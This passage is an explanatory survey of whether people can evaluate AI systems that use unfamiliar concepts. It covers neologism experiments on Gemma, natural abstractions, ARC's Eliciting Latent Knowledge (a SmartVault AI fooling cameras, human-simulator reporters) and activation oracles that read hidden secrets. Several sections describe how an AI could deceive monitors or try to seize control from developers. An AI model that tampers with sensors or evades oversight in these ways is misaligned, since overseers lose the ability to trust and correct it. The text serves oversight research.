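### New words for machine concepts

The puzzles avoided the need for a shared language, but people usually need a name for a concept to discuss it or combine it with others. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the arrangement of pieces each time. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines.

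Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would have trouble forming "houseboat" or "courthouse". A definition unfolded into millions of basic terms has the same problem.

A new word can also keep researchers from assuming too much. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded researchers that the network's version of sentiment might differ from the human one in ways nobody had noticed.

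Hewitt and colleagues tried their proposal on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word with its own embedding, wrote prompts that contained the word, and collected pairs of responses, one that fit the intended meaning and one that didn't. They then trained the new embedding to make the fitting responses more likely. The rest of the model didn't change, so it behaves as before when the new word is absent.

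One of the words meant roughly "make sure the response has the length I ask for". Gemma never met the length requirement on the test prompts when asked for long responses in ordinary English, but did so much more often when asked with the new word.

Another word stood for diversity. Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries about 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69). Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of success even with 100 tries. Adding the word made its guesses far more varied.

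Both examples teach a human concept to a machine, which is easier than the reverse because people already know what length and variety are. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to learn something from the model. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word to mean whatever distinguished the highest-scoring responses from the lowest. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" or "extremely not" good in this sense. On a five-point scale, Gemma gave the first kind an average of 3.8 and the second kind 3.2. When they asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave to refusals.

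So people learned a little from the word about how the model rates responses, but nothing they would have struggled to understand. Hewitt and colleagues grant that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a new word is most useful for ideas just beyond what people already know, as AlphaZero's concepts may have been for the grandmasters.

### A synonym for machines only

People can ask a model what a newly learned word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Gemma's suggestions included "lack", which they at first took for a mistake. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash,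 a different Google model that had never trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call words like "lack" "machine-only synonyms".

According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of this work, "lack" gives Gemma's answers a terse tone that the more obvious request for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce.

Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. When the researchers replaced each word with the model's own description of it, the figure was 83%, compared with 25% for the first synonym the model offered. This suggests that a model can sometimes put what it has learned into plain English. However, people already had these concepts, and Hewitt notes that nobody has worked out when the method succeeds.

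This test also measures whether a description works on a model, not whether a person understands it. "Lack" would pass the test but mislead any human reader. People understand brevity but don't connect it with the word "lack." Two AI systems might also share a concept that people don't have, and refer to it with a familiar-looking word. In a debate, that could be worse than jargon, because a judge would at least know to ask about an unknown term.

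### Natural abstractions

How often people will need new concepts depends on how much machine concepts differ from human ones. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy, but he is more optimistic on this question. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that the world itself leads many kinds of minds to learn roughly the same concepts.

The air in a bedroom contains roughly 10^27 molecules, but a person in the next room can ignore nearly all the details. A short summary, such as the temperature and pressure, is enough to describe how the air affects them. Wentworth claims that most systems are like this, and that the summaries are the concepts people use. An AI system that has to predict the same world with limited computing power would have good reason to use these concepts too.

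*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. Roughly, the concept has to account for how the parts of a system are related, and it must be possible to work it out from different parts. Temperature, for example, explains why thermometers at opposite ends of a room agree, and either thermometer is enough to measure it. People would still have to find out which of an AI system's concepts meet these conditions.

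Chess offers some evidence for the hypothesis. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, encoded them with 50–65% accuracy. The deeper layers might still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to read, so this doesn't prove that they use concepts unfamiliar to people.

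*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of Wentworth's hypothesis, describes two AI systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first develops a concept of blue. A defender would presumably attribute this to the cameras and keep the hypothesis. That seems fair, but AI systems also differ from people in what they observe and what they have to do. If every difference in concepts can be explained this way, the hypothesis predicts very little about what an evaluator will understand.

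*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a weaker claim by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they faced similar pressures. Minds that learn in similar environments may likewise arrive at the same concepts, but a change in architecture or training could make their concepts differ. This weaker claim fits the chess results better than the stronger one.

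### Plato and Aristotle

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared language models given captions with vision models given the matching pictures. Each model represents its inputs as points in a space, with similar inputs close together, and these layouts seemed to become more alike as the models became more capable.

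Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two problems with the measurements. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, which can make even unrelated layouts look similar. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the best match will be higher by chance alone.

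To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. Let τ be a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then rescaled each real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. If s = 0.4 and τ = 0.3, for instance, the corrected score is only about 0.14.

After this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of the overall layout, but remained about 0.85 on a measure of which items are each other's nearest neighbours. Two models might both place a picture of a dog near one of a wolf, but differ in how far they place either from a picture of a boat. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models have similar nearest neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis,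 and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of very strong agreement, and that the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, shows only a weak form.

Shared neighbourhoods might be enough for some teaching. The grandmasters studied groups of positions that belonged together in AlphaZero's network, without needing to know how it arranged the rest of chess. But the experiments on shared neighbourhoods compared models only with other models. Those models also learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, which may be part of the reason they agree.

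### How alien the concepts might be

Yudkowsky expects much less overlap. In a list of reasons for pessimism published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, he writes that an AI system's thought is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and would probably not translate well into anything people could understand. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth calls this the main difference between their views and gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks, attempts to read an AI system's concepts will find only loose correlations that fail in new situations.

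The first commenter on Wentworth's post grants that an AI system may well have a concept of electrons, since electrons are part of the world that everyone has to predict, but argues that "easy to understand" is different because what is easy depends on the mind doing the understanding. A system that experiences nothing like effort might sort problems by the methods that solve them and have no single category that matches the human one. The commenter thinks human values also depend heavily on facts about human minds.

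Another commenter answers that an AI system has to predict people too, and people act on their values, so it will probably need a concept of those values even if it doesn't share them. This seems right for systems that learn from human writing, but it is less reassuring about concepts that a system develops for its own work, which don't have to make sense to people.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow. While AI systems were catching up with people, each improvement gave them more in common with people, but a system that surpasses people may do so by using ideas that people don't have. Greater similarity between AI systems wouldn't close the gap, since several systems could share a concept that no person has yet learned.

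That might help an evaluator, because a second system with the concept could check the first one's work. But if both learned the concept from similar data, they might make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the work is correct. An evaluator who relied on the second system would also be trusting its judgement without being able to check it.

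## When explanation costs more than prediction

AlphaZero acquired its chess concepts as a by-product of learning to win, but teaching a few of them to grandmasters took a separate research project. If other fields are similar, AI systems could acquire concepts faster than anyone can explain them, and evaluators would fall behind even with honest assistants that taught well.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but doesn't reveal in its output. The argument assumes that debate and amplification both work.

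### The SmartVault

The argument uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes a camera's view of the room and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record afterwards. The system tests many sequences this way and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

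People can judge the video without understanding the actions. But a video of a diamond on its pedestal could mean that the diamond is safe, that a thief has replaced it with a fake, or that someone has put a picture in front of the camera. A search for good-looking videos may lead to any of these outcomes. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that, because a capable enough system might fool the new cameras too.

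They propose questioning the predictor instead. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a thief will put up a photograph, the photograph must appear somewhere in its calculations. So the developers attach a second model, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner understands this question even if the theft depends on ideas that nobody has.

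### Translating and simulating

The simplest way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer. For instance, a weak AI system could run the vault for a while, so that any tampering would be obvious. The developers would hope that the reporter keeps giving correct answers when a stronger system takes over. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

One of them, the direct translator, converts the predictor's description of the room into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space and have no separate entry for the diamond's location. The translator would find the points the diamond occupies and check whether they are inside the vault. The other possible reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

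| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters answer differently only on the perfect fake, and people can't label that case reliably. If they label it wrongly, their labels will match the simulator's answers, and training will favour the simulator.

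Christiano and colleagues search for a better training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be plausible but can be unlikely, because the aim is a method that works no matter how the predictor makes its predictions. The method must also take only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, or developers who skipped it would have an advantage.

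### A hundred vulnerabilities

The builder first looks for better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. This person knows what they did, so they can correctly label some cases that an observer would get wrong.

Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. An observer who checked three at random would have a 3% chance of including number 9. A reporter that imitated this observer would therefore give an answer that doesn't match the operator's label, while a direct translator would answer correctly.

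The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator, which checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. This simulator would agree with the operator wherever the translator did, so the new labels no longer help. But it still uses only concepts that people have. A stronger AI system might exploit transistor physics that no person understands to cause errors in computer memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough simulator would check its list, find nothing and answer that the diamond was safe.

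Like the shopper who overlooked the glued door seal, the observer who missed number 9 faced a time-limited barrier and would have understood the problem if the operator had pointed it out. The transistor attack creates a conceptual barrier, because an observer shown the exact transistor would still see nothing wrong.

### When AI assistants do the science

The natural remedy is to teach people the physics. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until a human operator understood transistors well enough to carry out the attack and label it. The thorough simulator would get that label wrong because it would still be using the old concepts.

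Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to train such assistants safely. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods succeed, setting aside every known difficulty with them, including obfuscated arguments. Within the time and resources available, the assistants would then do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. The breaker can still answer that "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

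Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors, whether or not anyone could say what an adjustment means. Scientists mostly improve their models of the world through changes they understand. There is no obvious reason why both processes should reach the same knowledge with the same effort.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version might predict them extremely well, but training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more resources.

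Suppose the SmartVault's predictor costs $100 million to train, and the developers are willing to spend another $10 million on oversight. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would cost $1 billion, the assistants can explain about 1% of it. They would presumably start with whatever seemed most important, but the transistor effect could easily be in the other 99%. If it were, a simulator that knew everything people had learned by then would pass every test they and their assistants could set but still miss the attack.

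This case matters for scalable oversight because nobody in it lies or makes a mistake. The usual question about debate is whether the honest side wins, but here it wins every debate that people have time to hold, and they still don't learn enough.

### Adopting the machine's model

"Imitative generalisation" is a speculative method for letting people use what gradient descent learns so efficiently. It searches through possible changes to a person's picture of the world, imagined as enormous sets of notes, and estimates how well the person would predict the videos with each set. AI assistants would help, since no one could read that many notes. The person then adopts the set that leads to the best predictions, uses it to operate the vault, and labels the results.

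Ideally, the notes would add transistor physics and leave familiar ideas such as "diamond" and "thief" unchanged. The breaker objects that there may be an ontology mismatch, because the best notes may describe the world in other terms and never mention diamonds or thieves. They might also keep the word "diamond" but use it for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. In either case, the person could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

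The textbook example of a conceptual mismatch is an AI system that models the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to be the real problem, since science is good at explaining how small things make up large ones. A system might also predict societies from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where neither the system's model nor the human one is a more detailed version of the other. In the language models of 2021, they saw some computations that people could recognise and many that people could not.

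They also call the more optimistic view plausible, and say they don't know enough to be confident. If Wentworth's natural abstractions exist, even the best notes should contain something close to "diamond". The chess evidence gives this some support but doesn't guarantee that a system would keep every concept people need.

### Making the wrong reporter expensive

As better labels don't separate the two reporters in the worst case, the builder turns to how they work. During training, the developers can minimise

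errors + λ × penalty,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should choose the one with the lower penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always higher for the simulator.

A penalty on complexity could favour a translator over a simulator when the predictor is small, but favour the simulator when the predictor is large. A simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If a small predictor needed a dictionary of 1 million parameters, the penalty would favour the translator. If a huge predictor, the kind that is hardest to oversee, needed a dictionary of 50 million, the penalty would favour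 the simulator.

Penalising computation time is more promising. A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to infer from the video what a human would believe. The penalty would favour the translator if the training questions were hard enough to slow the simulator down. Christiano and colleagues can't show that the questions would be this hard, but they can't rule out that a cleverly designed set would work.

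The builder also tries penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. A predictor that works through events in order would compute the theft before computing what the camera would show, so a translator could answer earlier than a simulator. The breaker imagines a thief who first makes the camera show a diamond permanently and will take the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can compute that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A bad reporter could therefore answer that the diamond is safe before a translator could answer at all.

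Another option is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since a simulator works with any predictor that produces video, while a dictionary works for only one language. A simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its intended predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. It would have little to store if the predictor were easy to describe, as a giant simulation of atoms could be, because every atom follows the same few laws.

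Finally, the builder compares answers across similar cases. In two nearly identical robberies, a torn screen might reveal the trick in only one. A simulator would report tampering only in that case, which should make people suspicious. The breaker responds with a simulator that also keeps its answers consistent across cases. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument for this last counterexample is far from conclusive.

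Overall, the penalties did better than the labels. The authors were fairly optimistic. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The authors could not say whether ontology mismatch was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. This suggests new ideas were hard to find, but it is weak evidence about whether a solution exists.

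### Five premises

The argument that honest AI assistants may not be enough depends on the following claims:

1. People will use AI systems that choose plans by their predicted results, even when nobody can follow the plans.
2. Some of those plans will rely on concepts that people don't have.
3. Explaining these concepts will cost much more than training the system that uses them.
4. Developers won't pay the extra cost.
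5. No cheap training method will reliably produce a direct translator.

People already accept moves they can't follow from chess programs, so they will plausibly accept plans they can't follow if the results look good. Christiano and colleagues recognise that people could refuse, but somebody would have a strong incentive to go ahead.

There is less evidence that plans will rely on concepts reviewers lack. Most of the ideas that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero seem to have been new combinations of familiar ones, and the transistor attack is a made-up example. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about AI monitoring usually expect it to fail eventually, when reviewers can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. That would be a conceptual barrier, though he adds that nobody knows when it will happen.

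Whether developers would pay for explanations depends partly on what companies and governments choose. A company in a race with its competitors might refuse to spend ten times its training budget on explanations. A government could still require the spending for a system that ran a power grid, or could forbid the system to carry out any plan its operators didn't understand. The authors limit how much extra computation a good solution can use because they want safety to remain affordable in a competitive market.

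The claim about training methods is also limited, because the breaker wins by describing one plausible predictor for which a method fails. The method might still work on every predictor that anyone builds. This standard is useful to researchers who want a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that explanation takes more computation than prediction. If that is true, people can't come to understand some attacks within a given budget, but those attacks may still be detectable in principle. If ten times the budget would have taught people the physics of the transistor attack, then they lacked a concept they could have learned, and their budget ran out before they learned it.

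### How much explanations cost

Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that there might be a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine their counterexample. They say only that the opposite is plausible on its face, because it is hard to see how to refute a breaker who answers "no" whenever asked whether a particular study would have revealed the missing fact.

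About a year later, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* discussed a conjecture that points the other way, that finding an explanation may be no harder than finding and running the model it explains. The post tests this idea on Conway's Game of Life, whose rules fit into perhaps 200 bits but can produce regularities that make sense only in terms of a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be much larger than the rules. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, suggest why such an explanation may still be easy to find. They can cause a noticeable regularity only if they turn up often in random grids, so a search through random grids should find them about as quickly as the simulation produces them.

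This is a reasonable argument, but the explanations might be useless to a human evaluator. The post describes an explanation of a 175-billion-parameter language model that could be as large as the model itself, and it calls an explanation that people can understand a significantly higher bar. The conjecture could therefore be true even if human understanding still required too much work.

The post also raises a problem for the original argument. Telling good actions from bad ones might itself be intractable, even with perfect labels. In that case the predictor would, in a sense, not "know" about the tampering at all, and a reporter would have nothing to translate.

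The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to explain some very small networks. *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, which learned simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain a network in ARC's sense, researchers have to reason from its structure to estimate how often it is right. For practical purposes, this estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. That is demanding because each example takes little computation to run. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 examples give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points.

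The researchers easily beat this standard on a network with 10 parameters that compares two numbers. With a handful of calculations, they worked out that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. Measuring that rate would have taken tens of thousands of examples. They more or less understood another network with 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest), and even built a better network by hand, but they couldn't explain the accuracy of the one gradient descent had found.

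The researchers' failure to explain a network with only 432 parameters is striking, given that large language models have billions. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult to reach for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. This partly supports the claim that explanation takes a lot of work. However, the researchers were trying to account for a network's accuracy, and someone who only wants to know whether a camera shows what really happened may need much less. Their failure also reflects the methods they had, which could improve.

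In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation in principle, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. He draws hope from the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and then reliably explained them by hand. If gradient descent can find more complicated behaviour than people can, it might also be able to find the explanations.

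David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, became sceptical of this research programme and gives his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One difficulty is that a program searching for explanations has to divide a limited budget among the parts of a model's behaviour, possibly before it is clear which parts matter.

### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC no longer expects people to read the explanations. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program would let a computer estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games would take. The estimate would fall if the program were not trying to win. The explanation would not, however, let anyone teach a person the rules of chess.

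The same approach might catch an AI system that was trying to take control from its developers. The developers would ask for the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when the attempt began. This is an attractive way around a conceptual barrier, because the machine would do the explaining and people would only have to understand the question, not the plan. Christiano points out that it fails if the system could succeed without an investigation finding anything. The developers would then need to ask about the causes of what they see, which is the same problem as in the SmartVault example.

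### Studying a finished model

Christiano and colleagues suggest that ontology mismatch may not leave them stuck, because people might be able to understand the predictor's model once they had it, even if they could never have discovered it by doing science.

They compare this to aliens who are simulating the universe giving us its source code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the output into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules themselves. With the code, they could watch which parts changed when someone walked across a room, and how the code relates to everyday objects might become obvious within a few years.

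The AlphaFold comparison concerns how much work it takes to build an explanation, and starting with a working model helps researchers a great deal. They can stop it at any step, change one number and see what happens, which they can't do with a real protein. This considerably weakens the argument that explanation takes more work than prediction. However, ARC had complete access to the 432-parameter network and still could not explain it. Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied that people might recognise the right translation. They wanted a procedure for recognising it in any model, and did not have one.

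A post from May 2026 discusses whether unlimited computing power would be enough. The argument is that researchers could then write down the human picture of the physical world and prove that the predictor's model reduces to it, much as physicists can show that Einstein's theory of gravity gives nearly the same results as Newton's under ordinary conditions. The physicists' derivation tells them what Newton's terms correspond to in the newer theory, and the researchers' proof would show which of the predictor's calculations correspond to a diamond.

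If this worked, it would confirm that the obstacle is a lack of time. It might not work, because a predictor could mix large-scale and small-scale descriptions, switch between several models of physics, or use rules of thumb that don't reduce to anything more basic. It also wouldn't help someone with limited time, the person the original argument is about.

Some critics think the builder's early strategies pursue the wrong goal. To get better labels, people have to find out what really happened in the vault, which requires automating science. But the owner mainly wants to know what the predictor has concluded, right or wrong. The critics would instead train the reporter on the work of experts in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. They would start early in training, while the predictor is simple, and follow each concept from the moment it appears.

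This seems sensible, since it spreads the work of explanation over the whole training period and uses the model's history. But a reporter trained this way would copy the experts' mistakes. The approach also needs experts who can interpret networks far larger than the ones ARC failed to interpret, and the predictor's concepts might change abruptly during training, as scientists' concepts did in Kuhn's examples.

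### Turning activations into language

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that look a lot like a reporter. They answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a text. The oracle receives these numbers in place of some of the words in its prompt. It trains on tasks with known answers, such as identifying which words came before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

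In tests that differed from this training, the oracles could recover biographical facts that researchers had added to the other model and a secret word they had trained it to hide. This is progress on latent knowledge. The training answers come from the text, not from anyone's opinion of it, so training doesn't reward an oracle for copying human mistakes. But the secrets in these tests were ordinary words and facts, and an oracle that can find them might not be able to usefully describe a concept that has no name in any language.

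Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also discusses, use a different check. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain most of the activation's information, but a person might not get the same information from it. Gemma's use of "lack" to ask for short answers would pass a similar test, because another model understood it.

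*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies models that play a word-guessing game based on Taboo, and warns that further training may give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. If one of those concepts were tampering, relying on the oracle as a safeguard would be worse than having none. The oracle's stated confidence would be little help in spotting the problem, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that it is a poor guide to whether the oracle is correct.

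*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) explored measuring uncertainty by asking an oracle for several answers and checking whether they agree. This should catch an oracle that is guessing, but not a human simulator, which could give the answer that the diamond was in the room every time because a person watching the video would believe it.

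## Whether some concepts are beyond human minds

In the SmartVault example, people never learn the physics behind the transistor attack because their budget runs out. Under cognitive closure, no budget would be large enough for them to learn it. Most of the philosophical debate about closure concerns consciousness and the limits of science, and much of it predates concerns about evaluating AI work.

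### The case for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in 1989, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P if the procedures M has for forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of P. The definition applies to kinds of mind, so a concept that one person happens to lack doesn't count. Closure also has no bearing on whether P is real. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real.

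McGinn points out that rats can't understand some things that monkeys can, and monkeys can't understand some things that people can. Minds are products of biology, like bodies, and each kind is good at some tasks and bad at others. The claim that human minds can solve every problem they can recognise needs an argument, and McGinn doesn't think anyone has one.

McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People can introspect their conscious states, but not how those states depend on the brain. A complete theory would also explain a bat's experience of echolocation, and understanding that theory would seem to require grasping what the experience is like, which McGinn thinks people can't do. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

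Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that any finite mind, whether or not it evolved, has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (as explained in *The end of science?* by Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020). If Fodor is right, AI systems have such limits too, but it doesn't follow that their limits are wider than ours.

The linguist Noam Chomsky separates "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) gives the example of rats, which can't be trained to solve a maze based on prime numbers, such as one that requires a turn at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Chomsky considers it a truism that people have such limits too, because the genes that let an animal grow arms also prevent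 it from growing wings, and he sees no reason for minds to be different.

### What the argument leaves open

The common argument is that every evolved mind has limits and human minds evolved, so some truths are beyond us. The astronomer Martin Rees makes a more cautious version of this argument in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, suggesting that people might be as unaware of some concepts crucial to understanding physical reality as a monkey is of meteorology.

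The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A mind can have limits and still be able to grasp every truth. Chomsky points out that people can't navigate as ants and bees do, but can sometimes match them by using instruments. Vlerick (2017) complains in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that vagueness about how our genes constrain science often leads people to conclude, without warrant, that we are closed to parts of the world.

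Even if some truths are beyond human minds, the argument doesn't identify any of them, so it can't show that they are useful or dangerous. Closure would defeat an evaluator only if an AI system had a concept that people can't learn, its work depended on that concept, and the evaluator had no other way to judge the work. An evaluator who lacks the concept might still be able to judge the work by its results, as a rat that can't learn the rule of a maze can still tell whether there is food at the end.

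The argument also doesn't show that the unreachable truths are harmless. Many rat poisons, for example, take days to work, so rats don't connect the illness with the bait.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI interpretability, suggests that advanced AI systems will probably keep roughly human concepts of everyday objects but develop strange ones in physics and mathematics. It reasons from human history, since people have gained new concepts for fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks, while their concept of a dog has hardly changed. The prediction seems plausible, though humans could still be able to learn the strange concepts.

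### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure because he thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can make up for both. If he is right, people could eventually overcome every barrier to judging AI work, although it might take a very long time.

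In reply to an earlier book by Deutsch, Chomsky argues that infinite does not mean limitless. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from endless progress that nothing is out of reach. It doesn't work as well against the argument from computation, because a universal computer can run every program that any other computer can, not just infinitely many of them.

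The step from computing to understanding is weaker. With enough paper, someone could carry out an AI system's computations by hand and still be unable to judge its work, like the 10th-century reader who simulates an air conditioner without realizing it.

Deutsch's second argument, which relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, is that all thinkers, human or artificial, create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. But two minds could share this method and still differ in which guesses they ever make, and Deutsch himself says there are far too many possible ideas to search exhaustively. A system that had found an idea could teach it to people, but the dispute is over whether they could always understand it.

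### Minds with tools and colleagues

Boudry and colleagues make a more modest case against closure, objecting that its defenders usually consider only a single unaided brain. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but people have built detectors that turn it into something they can see. Writing also extends memory, and climate scientists use computers to model the atmosphere instead of doing it in their heads. People also divide up the work of understanding. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but physicists collectively do.

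In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have noted that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since.

Boudry and colleagues expect that if human understanding has limits, each further step will take more effort, but no particular step will be impossible. They put the burden of proof on those who believe in closure, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented, could ever help. To be sure that consciousness is beyond us, McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the mind can't understand consciousness.

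This is a strong objection to McGinn's confidence, but it is less useful for deciding how far to rely on human review, because the lack of proof that a concept is beyond people doesn't show that they can learn it. Boudry and colleagues accept that humans may never fully represent some parts of reality. Even a concept that people could eventually learn may take longer to grasp than an evaluator's deadline allows.

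The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom they quote, adds that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question sets in motion "the very process that might well prove you wrong", because the question becomes a topic of investigation. McGinn answered by imagining a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could notice that water boils and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. Dennett's point also doesn't apply when people don't know there is a question to ask, just as rats presumably don't wonder about primes.

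### Concepts nobody could translate

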